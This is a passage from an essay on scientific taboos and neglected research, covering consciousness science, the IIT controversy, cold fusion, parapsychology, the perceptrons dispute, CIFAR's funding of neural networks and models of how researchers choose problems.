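In the usual story, the ban ended in 1990, when Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch called for a search for the "neural correlates" of consciousness, the brain activity that goes with a particular experience. They suggested starting with visual awareness because neuroscientists already knew a lot about the visual system. Their first candidate was a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second in the cortex. Later evidence ruled out the idea that consciousness depends uniquely on this rhythm, but the proposal was testable,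 and Crick was too eminent to be dismissed as a crank. A scientific society, journals and regular conferences followed within a few years.

Semir Zeki, a neurobiologist at University College London, doubted this story while the revival was still under way. In Times Higher Education's *Great Thinkers need apply* (1996), he found it hard to believe that scientists who were making real advances would have let behaviourists silence them for so long. He credited the revival to new instruments. Once researchers could record from nerve cells in awake animals, they had to ask about attention, and brain imaging then made consciousness an unavoidable subject.

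Imaging and Crick's campaign arrived at nearly the same time, so we cannot tell from the dates which mattered more. Zeki also overlooks self-censorship, since researchers who never start on a question have no advances to defend.

### Patients outside the ban

LeDoux and his co-authors also show that, contrary to the usual story, the research never stopped. Doctors had not accepted the behaviourists' rule. In the 1930s and 1940s the Montreal neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of awake epileptic patients to find the areas he must not cut, and he asked them what they experienced. Some psychologists objected to the rule too. Karl Lashley, a friend of Watson's, criticised the behaviourists in print in 1923 for their rigid views on consciousness. By the 1950s leading brain researchers were attending conferences on consciousness.

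Three groups of patients supplied the most important evidence, beginning with people with amnesia. Brenda Milner, a doctoral student at McGill University, tested 45 of Penfield's patients with damage to the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, for a thesis that was in print by 1954. She later studied her best-known subject, a man known as HM. After surgeons removed part of both his temporal lobes, he could form almost no new memories that he could recall. Yet he got better at tracing a drawing while watching his hand in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised.

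Researchers next studied split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. In the early 1960s Michael Gazzaniga, a graduate student of Roger Sperry's at Caltech, flashed pictures to one side of their view for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for them to move their eyes. A picture on the left reaches only the right half of the brain, which in most people cannot speak. The patients could not name what it showed, but they could point to the matching object with the left hand.

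In the 1970s Gazzaniga studied a patient who could read with both halves of his brain but speak only with the left. When Gazzaniga showed the words "stand up" only to the right half, the patient stood. When asked why, he said he needed to stretch. The left half had not seen the instruction, so it had apparently invented a reason.

### A blindsight experiment

The third group had damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Damage on one side leaves a person apparently blind in the opposite half of the visual field. Lawrence Weiskrantz, a psychologist who moved from the United States to Cambridge and later Oxford, tested such patients as follows:

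1. He presented a stimulus in the half of the visual field where the patient reported seeing nothing.
2. The patient had to choose between fixed answers about the stimulus, and to guess if necessary.
3. The patient then pressed a "commentary key" to show whether he had consciously seen the stimulus or had answered on some other basis.
4. Weiskrantz compared the number of correct answers with the number that chance would produce, and checked what the patient had reported on those trials.

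The patients guessed far better than chance while reporting that they had seen nothing. Weiskrantz called this "blindsight". In 1967 he and Nicholas Humphrey had described a monkey, Helen, that could still reach for things after losing the visual cortex on both sides, but they could not ask her what she saw.

The commentary key was unusual because it let Weiskrantz ask about experience, where a strict behaviourist would have recorded only the guess. A key press is as easy to observe as any other response, so he was still collecting the kind of data that Watson had demanded.

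Sceptics suggested that the patients saw the stimuli dimly but were reluctant to say so. Researchers therefore compared blindsight with ordinary faint vision. Blindsight patients were worse at detecting whether a stimulus was there than their success at choosing between answers would predict. People with normal sight do not show this gap when they look at something faint. Other critics thought that scraps of visual cortex might have survived the damage. But monkeys show the same pattern even after surgeons have removed the area and confirmed that none is left.

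The dispute has not ended. Zeki called blindsight highly controversial in 1996 and pointed out that some people with this damage are conscious of movement. LeDoux and colleagues accept that such patients sometimes have visual experiences. These experiences limit what the damage explains, but they don't account for the correct guesses on trials where a patient reports no experience.

The ban was therefore real but narrower than the usual story suggests. Epilepsy and brain damage gave these researchers a medical reason to test people, much as infertility and impotence had helped Masters and Johnson. Researchers who wanted to study healthy people's experience had no such reason. Milner could present her thesis as work on learning and memory. Researchers distinguished conscious from unconscious memory only later, and Larry Squire and Neal Cohen proposed their version of the distinction in 1980.

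LeDoux and Lau also have a stake in this history, because both favour theories that give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They conclude that all three lines of patient research point to that region.

### Lau and Michel's vicious cycle

Lau, a neuroscientist, and Michel, a philosopher, have also proposed a model of how a taboo can harm a field long after the formal ban has gone. It has four steps:

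- Researchers who need a job avoid the topic. Eminent scientists with secure posts take it up, and they favour sweeping theories because they can afford to be wrong.
- Supporters praise these "gurus" and gain standing from the association.
- Few competent critics remain, so weak claims survive. The field's reputation sinks and funders stay away.
- Poor prospects deter ordinary scientists, and the topic remains taboo.

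John Eccles fits the first step well. He won a Nobel Prize for careful work on how nerve cells signal to one another, but also proposed that the mind acts on the brain like a quantum probability field. As early as 1951, he cited experiments on psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Lau and Michel's other examples include Sperry, Penfield and the physicist Roger Penrose.

The Nobel Prizes explain less than the model suggests, because they came after the work. Eccles cited psychokinesis twelve years before his 1963 prize, and Sperry published the paper on consciousness that Lau and Michel cite twelve years before his 1981 prize. But both already had secure careers, and the argument depends on that security rather than on the prizes.

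Milner and Gazzaniga are better counterexamples, because they did their first patient studies as students. But they had eminent supervisors, and neither had to call the work consciousness research. Weiskrantz and Crick had the security the model requires, and they used it to ask small questions about vision. A secure post may let scientists take up a taboo topic without making them more likely to propose grand theories.

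Fame and age could lead scientists to propose grand theories even without a taboo. Lau and Michel mention that B. F. Skinner, the most famous behaviourist after Watson, also speculated loosely about human nature late in his career. They do not count how many eminent newcomers to consciousness research made sweeping claims, or compare them with eminent scientists who moved into other fields.

Their example of the second step is the partnership between Eccles and the philosopher Karl Popper, who published *The Self and Its Brain* together in 1977. Popper's support made Eccles look more credible, and Popper gained a distinguished scientist who took his views seriously. But Popper was already famous, and people who agree often praise each other without hoping to gain by it.

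Zeki's complaint is more persuasive because he had no model to defend. He described neurobiologists who applauded the "Great Thinkers" and supplied them with facts, hoping to share in their glory. But he was only one angry reviewer. Lau and Michel's example of Freud partly counts against their argument, because psychiatrists dropped his ideas even though admirers in the humanities kept him influential.

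The third step has the best evidence. The economists Akerlof and Michaillat have modelled how a small group can keep a false theory alive by promoting its own members. Researchers at Tel Aviv University built a database of experiments on theories of consciousness. In their original analysis, only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory, and only 7% tested more than one. By mid-2025 the database held 511 experiments. For integrated information theory, one of the best-known theories, researchers interpreted 125 experiments as support and 10 as a challenge. But researchers in other parts of psychology also prefer to confirm their ideas, so the taboo may not be the cause.

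The link from weak criticism to poor funding looks doubtful. Michel, Fleming and colleagues (2018), in *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science*, report the opinions of 249 people, of whom 80% worked in academia. About a third thought consciousness research less rigorous than other neuroscience, and 8% thought it more rigorous. The respondents also compared it with social neuroscience, which studies the brain in social life:

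| Compared with social neuroscience, consciousness research is ... | Agree | Say the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| more rigorous | 33% | 10% |
| harder to fund | 31% | 6% |
| harder to find a job in | 41% | 3% |

If funders were punishing a lack of rigour, social neuroscience should have had more trouble. The respondents may instead have been describing a stigma penalty, a loss of credit caused by the topic itself. The survey recruited people through social media and recorded opinions rather than decisions about grants or jobs. Lau and Michel helped run it and published a result that counts against their own model.

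*Opportunities and challenges for a maturing science of consciousness* (Michel, Beck and colleagues, 2019), a joint statement by 58 researchers, reports that projects on consciousness received 0.25% of European Research Council grants between 2007 and 2017. The share at the US National Institutes of Health was a tenth of that. Europeans and Americans read the same sweeping theories, so the theories can't explain the gap. Behaviourism had always been strongest in America, and its influence may have lasted longer there.

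The last step has not kept all newcomers away. The survey's respondents were 37 years old on average, and 78% thought the field was making progress. But the joint statement warns that some young researchers feel compelled to move to areas that are easier to fund.

### Rival theorists agree on tests

Researchers in a field with too little criticism can try to organize it through adversarial collaboration, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed. Opponents design an experiment together and commit in advance to what each theory predicts. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a private funder, had launched five such collaborations on consciousness by 2025. Lau and Michel worry that private funding depends more on personal connections than on quality, but in this case it paid for some of the strictest tests in the field.

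The first collaboration, Cogitate, began in 2019 and tested two theories against each other. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network that includes the prefrontal cortex. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another as a whole, measured by a number called phi. Its supporters expect phi to be highest towards the back of the brain. Under this theory, some non-living systems could in principle be conscious too.

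*An adversarial collaboration protocol* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan. Leading supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions and on what would count as a failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants watched faces, objects, letters and invented letters, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They looked out for particular targets, so the researchers could separate seeing a picture from having to act on it. Scanners recorded brain activity in most participants, and 34 epilepsy patients had electrodes inside their skulls.

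Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*:

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Best at the back | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly showed which way a face was turned |
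| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture stays | A burst when it appears and another when it goes | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory; an exploratory one found the brief links |

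The missing second burst is a serious problem for workspace theory. The prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the same pictures appeared, so the electrodes were working. For integrated information theory, the worst result was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, but that test was weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

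Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and printed each side's interpretation. They tested where and when the theories predicted brain activity, since nobody could directly test the mathematical or computational ideas behind either one. A theorist can therefore move the predicted activity to another part of the brain and keep the theory. Even so, both sides had said beforehand what results would count against their theories, which was rare in this literature.

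### A letter about pseudoscience

The Cogitate team presented its first results in June 2023, and *Science*, *Nature* and the *New York Times* covered them, according to The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works*. In September, 124 scholars posted a letter online arguing that integrated information theory should be labeled "pseudoscience", as Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reported. They objected that the press had celebrated the theory as a leading one that had passed empirical tests. Lau, Michel and LeDoux were among the signers.

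The complaint had been building for years. In the 2018 survey, respondents as a whole preferred workspace theory, but people outside the field favoured integrated information theory. Michel and his co-authors suspected that heavy media promotion was one reason. The 2019 joint statement gave the claim that a set of switched-off logic gates could be conscious as an example of an untestable claim. Critics say this claim follows from integrated information theory.

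Many researchers who disliked the theory objected more strongly to the letter. The philosopher David Chalmers, a member of the Cogitate team, feared damage to the whole field and compared using the word "pseudoscience" to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute", in a post that ScienceAlert reproduced. Johannes Fahrenfort of VU Amsterdam agreed that the theory had little empirical support, but thought this didn't justify the label. The philosopher James Ladyman said the theory looked like a serious attempt to understand consciousness, unlike astrology or homeopathy, according to a news report on the blog Ethical Psychology. Erik Hoel, who took his doctorate under Tononi, published a point-by-point rebuttal, *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, in The Intrinsic Perspective.

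The critics of integrated information theory later made a more careful case. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz, Cheng et al., 2025) argues that the theory is unscientific because nobody could test its core claims even in principle.

The letter is a clear case of boundary-work. Some signatories support competing theories and want the same grants, but they were right that Cogitate had not tested phi. However, nobody circulated a letter about workspace theory, even though Cogitate had not tested the core of that theory either.

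The INTREPID collaboration may come closer to testing the core of integrated information theory, which holds that experience depends on what a network's cells could do as well as on what they are doing. If so, a silent cell that is able to fire should contribute something to experience that a disabled cell does not. INTREPID is using light to switch off cells in the visual cortex of mice, to find out whether disabling cells affects vision differently from leaving them silent. The experiment could count against the theory, though a positive result would not prove that phi, the theory's measure of integrated information, is consciousness.

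The theory that 124 researchers wanted to exclude has also inspired a useful medical test. Doctors send a magnetic pulse into a patient's brain and measure how complex the response is. A complex response can reveal that an unresponsive patient is still conscious. Researchers might not have developed the test without the theory, although the test doesn't measure phi and its results fit workspace theory as well.

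### The field in 2026

More tests are on the way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the Cogitate contest for mice and non-human primates. Two other collaborations compare theories in which a person is conscious of something only if the brain also represents its own state.

The number of theories keeps growing. *Consciousness science* cites a count of more than 200 approaches and describes an "uneasy stasis". Most neuroscientists still work on other things. At their main American meeting in 2023, 92 abstracts included the word "consciousness", compared with 4,297 that mentioned "behavior".

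Hoel is harsher in *We Consciousness Researchers Have Failed You*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective in 2026. He accuses his colleagues of promoting pet theories for decades while the public debate over conscious AI made answers urgent. He blames a lack of money. Of 103,280 NIH grants between 2007 and 2017, only five directly concerned the contents of consciousness, meaning what a person experiences while awake. A new theory costs nothing, so researchers with no budget for experiments produce theories. Hoel is raising money for his own research institute, which gives him a reason to stress this explanation.

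He credits Nobel Prize winners such as Crick with making the subject acceptable again, whereas Lau and Michel think eminent newcomers helped keep it disreputable. Both could be right if famous scientists made consciousness acceptable to discuss without making it easier for a young researcher to get hired.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper on the gaps in current methods, puts more of the blame on measurement, arguing that the Cogitate results revealed more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories. More money would help only if it paid for better methods, and more theories would not help.

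American researchers have also tried to change how they describe their work. In 2022 the neuroscientists Brian Odegaard and Megan Peters brought 20 of them together with officials from four federal funding agencies. Based on that meeting, *Aligning consciousness science and U.S. funding agency priorities* (Bradford, Shen and colleagues, 2024) advises applicants to avoid words such as "qualia", a philosopher's term for the felt qualities of experience. It recommends using "perceptual awareness" instead, defining it exactly, and connecting the project with something the agency already wants, such as research on attention or AI.

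This is good advice for any applicant, and Edward Fry did something similar when he presented his Bell test as a way to measure the lifetimes of atoms. If researchers follow it, a search for grants that mention consciousness will miss some of the work on it.

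## Cases where rejection held, and the case of neural networks

Bell tests, sleep research and consciousness research all became respectable after years of neglect or ridicule, which is partly why people write their histories. Few historians write about an idea that stayed rejected unless it caused a scandal. Readers of these histories are therefore likely to overestimate how often rejected ideas turn out to be right. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that survived.

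Suppose scientists reject 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are correct, and historians later write about 18 of the correct ideas and 5 of the wrong ones. Somebody who reads all 23 histories will find that 78% of the rejected ideas in them were correct, although only 2% of all the rejected ideas were. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Books about vindicated scientists are popular. In *The Greatest “I Told You So” Moments in History*, Matt Kaplan introduces his own book about scientists who, according to its subtitle, were ridiculed, exiled and imprisoned "for Being Right". Such a book can describe how ego and hierarchy hold back good ideas, but it leaves out the people who were ridiculed for being wrong.

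Even the stories of mavericks who were later vindicated are often exaggerated. The Slate Star Codex post *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) checked the first ten names on a viral list of such mavericks and found most of the claims unimpressive. One of the ten was Svante Arrhenius, who proposed that dissolved salts split into charged particles. His examiners at Uppsala gave his 1884 thesis a poor grade, but leading chemists abroad soon took up the idea, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1903.

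The Slate Star Codex post *How Common Are Science Failures?* suggests counting how often a scientific consensus has failed, after deciding which cases are recent and similar enough to include. That count would be useful, but it would measure how often accepted theories are wrong. Scientists reject far more ideas than they accept, so the share of rejected ideas that are right could be much smaller.

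### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Their negative electrode was palladium, a metal that soaks up hydrogen. They measured more heat than the current and any known chemical reaction could supply, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

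Physicists had good reasons to doubt Fleischmann and Pons's claim that they had achieved fusion. Nuclei repel each other, so fusion at a measurable rate normally needs temperatures above about 20 million degrees. About half of all fusions between deuterium nuclei release a neutron. A reaction producing one watt of heat would therefore release nearly a trillion neutrons a second, which would soon kill anybody standing beside the apparatus. Fleischmann and Pons detected far fewer.

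Other laboratories failed to reproduce the heat reliably. In November 1989 a panel appointed by the US Department of Energy advised against any special funding. Greshko (2019) writes in National Geographic that physicists quickly labelled the subject a lost cause. According to the science writer Philip Ball, many now consider it a classic example of "pathological science", the chemist Irving Langmuir's name for research in which scientists fool themselves.

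The stigma of cold fusion spread to related questions. In 2004 a second Department of Energy review recommended research on how metals absorb deuterium and on the particles that some experimenters had reported. Few university laboratories took up this work, although studying hydrogen in palladium did not require believing in cold fusion.

### Google's re-examination

In 2015 Matthew Trevithick of Google approached Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at the University of British Columbia. Google put $10 million into a team of about 30, who worked so quietly that some of Berlinguette's own research group did not know about it, according to Physics World. The team published its results in *Nature* in 2019, after testing three of the best-known claims:

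- Researchers at SRI International in California had reported extra heat only when palladium held more than 0.875 hydrogen atoms for each atom of metal. Google's team rarely got that far. In water-based cells, only one sample exceeded the threshold, reaching 0.96. The team also found calibration errors that could make the loading look higher than it was.
- Italian researchers and others had reported extra heat from metal powders heated in hydrogen. The team spent 16 months testing 420 samples of nickel powder with a hydrogen-rich compound. Their instruments could detect an excess of about 10%, and they found none.
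- A group at Los Alamos had reported tritium, a product of fusion, after driving deuterium into palladium with pulses of electricity. Google's team detected neutrons from ordinary fusion at unusually low energies, but no extra tritium.

The nickel powder result is strong evidence against the large effects that people had claimed. The palladium result is weaker because the team could seldom create the conditions that the SRI researchers had specified. The team therefore said that cold fusion was neither proven nor ruled out. But its defenders can always name another untried condition, and in thirty years they have not produced an experiment that sceptics can repeat.

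The funding did lead to useful by-products. The team developed better ways to measure hydrogen in metals, published the design of a calorimeter (an instrument that measures heat) for extreme temperatures, and found a way to use hydrogen from electrolysis directly in chemical manufacturing.

Some of the team later built the Thunderbird Reactor, a small particle accelerator joined to an electrochemical cell. The accelerator fires deuterium into one side of a palladium target, and the cell loads more deuterium from the other side. Berlinguette explains in *The Thunderbird Reactor* that the extra fuel raises the fusion rate by 15%. But Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) points out that the fusion comes from bombarding the target with high-energy ions, and that the machine uses far more energy than it produces. The reactor does not confirm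 what Fleischmann and Pons claimed.

Ball writes that the team "has now been vindicated", which is true of its argument that hydrogen in palladium deserved study. Physicists were right to reject the 1989 cold fusion claim, but they let its reputation put people off a reasonable question in materials science. It is less clear whether that question was wrongly neglected, since nobody knows what $10 million would have achieved in a more ordinary area of chemistry.

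The stigma has since weakened a little. In 2023 ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for risky projects, funded eight teams to look for low-energy nuclear reactions, the name many researchers now prefer for cold fusion. A member of one of the teams, writing in the Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold*, still calls the subject a "third rail" of physics.

### Parapsychology

Parapsychologists study telepathy, precognition and other supposed psychic powers. Prejudice alone cannot explain their low standing, because they had many of the things that make a field respectable. From the 1930s J. B. Rhine ran a laboratory at Duke University, where people tried to guess which of five symbols was on a hidden card, and in 1937 he helped found a journal. In 1969 the American Association for the Advancement of Science accepted the Parapsychological Association as an affiliate.

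But the evidence did not improve with time. In a later type of experiment, a person in mild sensory isolation tries to identify which of four pictures someone elsewhere is looking at. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In 1994 Daryl Bem and Charles Honorton reported a 32% success rate, but when Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman combined 30 later studies in 1999, they found almost no effect. Rhine's chosen successor, Walter Levy, resigned in 1974 after colleagues caught him faking data.

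No parapsychologist has been able to give a sceptic instructions that reliably produce telepathy. Parapsychologists can fairly say that they have had little money and few colleagues, but Aserinsky had poor equipment too, and others could still repeat his sleep recordings.

In 2011 Bem, an eminent social psychologist at Cornell, published *Feeling the Future* in a leading psychology journal. He described nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, mostly standard psychology experiments with the usual order of steps reversed. In one, students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and a computer chose the position at random after they guessed. With erotic pictures they were right 53.1% of the time. In another, students remembered more of the words they would practise after the test than of the words they would not. Eight of the nine experiments gave a statistically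 significant result, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time.

The journal's reviewers accepted the paper because Bem had followed the usual rules. Readers could believe in precognition or conclude that the rules were too weak. In the same issue, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues argued that the rules were at fault. They thought that Bem had explored his data in ways that made chance findings likely, and that an improbable claim needs stronger evidence. If the odds of precognition being real are one in a million, a result twenty times as likely with precognition as without it raises them only to one in 50,000.

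A stubborn critic can use this argument to dismiss any finding, so repeating the experiments was a fairer test. Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French ran the word experiment three times and found no effect. The journal that had published Bem's paper would not consider theirs because the journal did not publish replications. In 2023 Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues reported a repeat of the curtain experiment, using a design they had developed with both believers and sceptics. Their 2,115 participants made 37,836 guesses and were right 49.89% of the time.

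Other psychologists were finding the same weaknesses in ordinary research. Also in 2011, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed that a few common choices, such as testing more people when a result falls just short, could raise the rate of false positives from 5% to 61%. In 2015 a large collaboration reported its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the originals had found significant effects, but only 36% of the repeats did. Bem's paper and a major fraud by the psychologist Diederik Stapel, which also came to light in 2011, both helped prompt this scrutiny. Bem's paper was hard to ignore because most psychologists were sure that its conclusion was false but could not easily say what he had done wrong.

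### What Minsky and Papert proved

A neural network is a set of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers train a network by adjusting its weights until it gives the right answers.

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early neural network funded by the US Office of Naval Research. A newspaper headline called it a "Frankenstein Monster". One version had 400 light sensors connected to 512 intermediate units, which fed eight outputs. Training changed only the weights leading to the outputs. Rosenblatt correctly claimed that his training method would find suitable weights whenever they existed.

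Marvin Minsky of MIT, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers give a computer explicit symbols and rules. He and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) shows that the two wanted to stop funding for perceptrons. Papert later admitted "some hostility" behind the work.

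But their mathematics was sound. Suppose a single unit with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t* has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should switch on when exactly one input is 1.

1. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative.
2. It must switch on for either input alone, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*.
3. Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, and therefore greater than *t*, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights works.

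Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether an image contains an odd or even number of black dots only if at least one intermediate unit is connected to every point of the image. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, some units need more and more connections as the image grows. These requirements defeated the purpose of a perceptron, which was to combine many small pieces of local information.

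Minsky and Papert did not prove that networks with more trainable layers would fail. An extra unit solves the two-input problem if it switches on only when both inputs are 1 and then subtracts 2 from the total. Researchers already knew this in the early 1960s, but they had no good method for training such networks. Minsky and Papert wrote that it was their "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile". They also wrote that whether this judgement was right was an important question to investigate.

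Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970 that people, too, cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. He also complained that the two had studied a machine that no perceptron enthusiast would consider typical.

### How the argument ended

Minsky later said that the book had put a stop to papers on perceptrons, but the field was already in trouble. Bernard Widrow, who had built similar networks at Stanford, had turned to antennas and telephone systems. The group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its funding for neural networks in 1966 and moved into symbolic AI. According to Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt had failed to get the large sums he wanted well before 1969. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

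ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, backed symbolic AI and had much more money than the funders of neural networks. Denicoff recalled that his office could offer a project $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. So when *Perceptrons* appeared, few people had the money or motive to answer it, and many readers took it as proof that neural networks were hopeless.

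In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) attributes this reading of *Perceptrons* to the rise of symbolic AI and its control of resources. He also argues that technical superiority cannot explain why a controversy ended, because which side counts as superior is settled in the controversy itself. He is convincing about how people misread the book, but his general argument goes too far. Cold fusion's critics also had more money and better access to journals, yet thirty years of experiments have not overturned their verdict.

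Nils Nilsson, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute, gives a simpler explanation in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*. He says neural networks fell out of favour mainly because nobody could work out how to train ones with several layers. This was a good reason to spend less on them, but not to treat the training problem as closed.

In the 1980s researchers adopted a solution called backpropagation. A computer compares the network's output with the correct answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. Interest in neural networks revived, and people began retelling the history of the controversy. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert objected that the popular version cast him in a fairy tale.

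The revival did not last. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who had helped popularise backpropagation, writes in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute* that neural networks were "wiped out again" in the 1990s because other methods worked better on the modest amounts of data then available. This second rejection rested on fair comparisons of performance, but those comparisons could not show what would happen with far more data.

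### The Canadian programme

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that receives much of its money from governments, helped bring Hinton to Canada in 1987 with a fellowship. In 2004 he and several colleagues proposed a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. They wanted to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways, according to Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*.

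About 15 people, including computer scientists, biologists and engineers, came to a meeting in Vancouver to make the case. Mel Silverman, a physician by training who recommended programmes to the institute, liked the project's ambition and noticed that the others went quiet when Hinton spoke.

Hemmadi (2024) reports in *‘Future leaders’* that CIFAR committed 2.5 million Canadian dollars over five years. Divided among 15 people, that would have been about $33,000 each a year, too little to run a laboratory. The programme mainly brought together researchers who had other support, including Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York. It held its first summer school in Toronto in 2005, with 28 people. Professors lectured in the mornings, and on some afternoons the students tested models together.

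In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a competition to identify the objects in photographs. They trained a network with eight layers of adjustable weights on 1.2 million labelled images, using two graphics processors made for computer games. Each program had five guesses per photograph. Theirs missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry. Within a few years, most researchers in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

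### What CIFAR could have known

In 2004 CIFAR had better evidence for neural networks than anyone had for cold fusion or telepathy. The main objection from the 1960s no longer applied, because backpropagation could train networks with several layers. Banks were already using LeCun's networks to read handwritten cheques. Computers were getting cheaper and faster every year, and Hinton had a strong record.

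CIFAR could not have known how well large networks would work, because the collection of labelled photographs used in 2012 did not yet exist and few people were using graphics processors for neural network calculations. The programme also achieved only part of what it set out to do, since researchers still do not fully understand how the brain learns to see.

Silverman's impression of the Vancouver meeting was weak evidence, because followers of a mistaken scientist can be just as respectful. But CIFAR was risking little money and could stop after five years. It renewed the programme in 2008, four years before the famous result, and spent about $10 million over the first decade.

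In *Our Story*, CIFAR credits itself with "kickstarting the revolution in artificial intelligence". Hinton shares the credit more widely, naming both CIFAR and Canada's national science and engineering research council as funders between 1987 and 2017. The 2012 result also depended on photographs collected by Fei-Fei Li's group in the United States, processors developed for games, and a type of network that LeCun had worked on at Bell Labs in the 1980s.

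Without the programme, somebody would probably still have achieved a result like Hinton's within a few years. The best evidence comes from a group in Switzerland. Dan Cireşan and colleagues, working with Jürgen Schmidhuber, trained similar networks on graphics processors and won image-recognition contests in 2011. The C.D. Howe Institute (2025), a Canadian think tank, notes that many people think Schmidhuber deserves more credit than he has received.

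CIFAR's money probably did more to keep the community together. Kyunghyun Cho, who was studying neural networks in Finland in the early 2010s, told Hemmadi that only a few groups in the world were publishing on them. Several early summer-school students later held important posts at AI companies. Without the programme, some might have chosen a safer subject, and companies would have had fewer experts to hire after 2012. Nobody can say how many, because there was no similar group of unsupported students to compare them with.

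Survivorship bias affects the reputations of funders too. Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* calls the 2004 programme the institute's most notable success. One success, chosen afterwards from a portfolio that goes back to the 1980s, cannot show whether CIFAR was good at picking neglected subjects or funded enough programmes for one to succeed.

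## Models of how scientists choose problems

A few groups kept working on neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s while most of their colleagues preferred other methods. If every researcher had chosen the approach that looked most promising, nobody would have stayed. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of how many researchers a community should keep on an approach that looks worse, and whether researchers who want credit will choose it on their own. Each model isolates one possible cause of neglect, though a real field can have several at once.

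### Kitcher's chemists

The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists in 1787 choosing between two theories of burning. The older theory held that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry denied it. In his example, the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49 until noon on 23 April, when Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the odds. If every chemist follows the evidence, the whole profession changes sides as soon as the news arrives. Each chemist is being reasonable, but both before and after the experiment, a two-point difference leaves nobody working on the other theory.

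Kitcher calculated when a research community should divide its work between two rival theories. He assumed that the loss from backing the wrong theory equals the gain from backing the right one. If the odds are 51 to 49 that the favored theory is true, and the true theory has an even chance of overcoming its problems, the community should divide as long as settling the dispute later is worth more than 4% as much as backing the right theory from the start.

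Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. Kitcher thought geology was better off with du Toit, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

Ambition can divide scientists among different methods without anybody planning it. Suppose that chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and have two methods, one clearly better. Chemists who care only about using the best method will all choose the same one. If they instead want the prize for the discovery, some will switch to the other method, because each has only a small chance of winning with a crowded one. A community of selfish researchers can therefore do better than one whose members care only about using the best method, because it tries both.

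### A worked example with a stigma penalty

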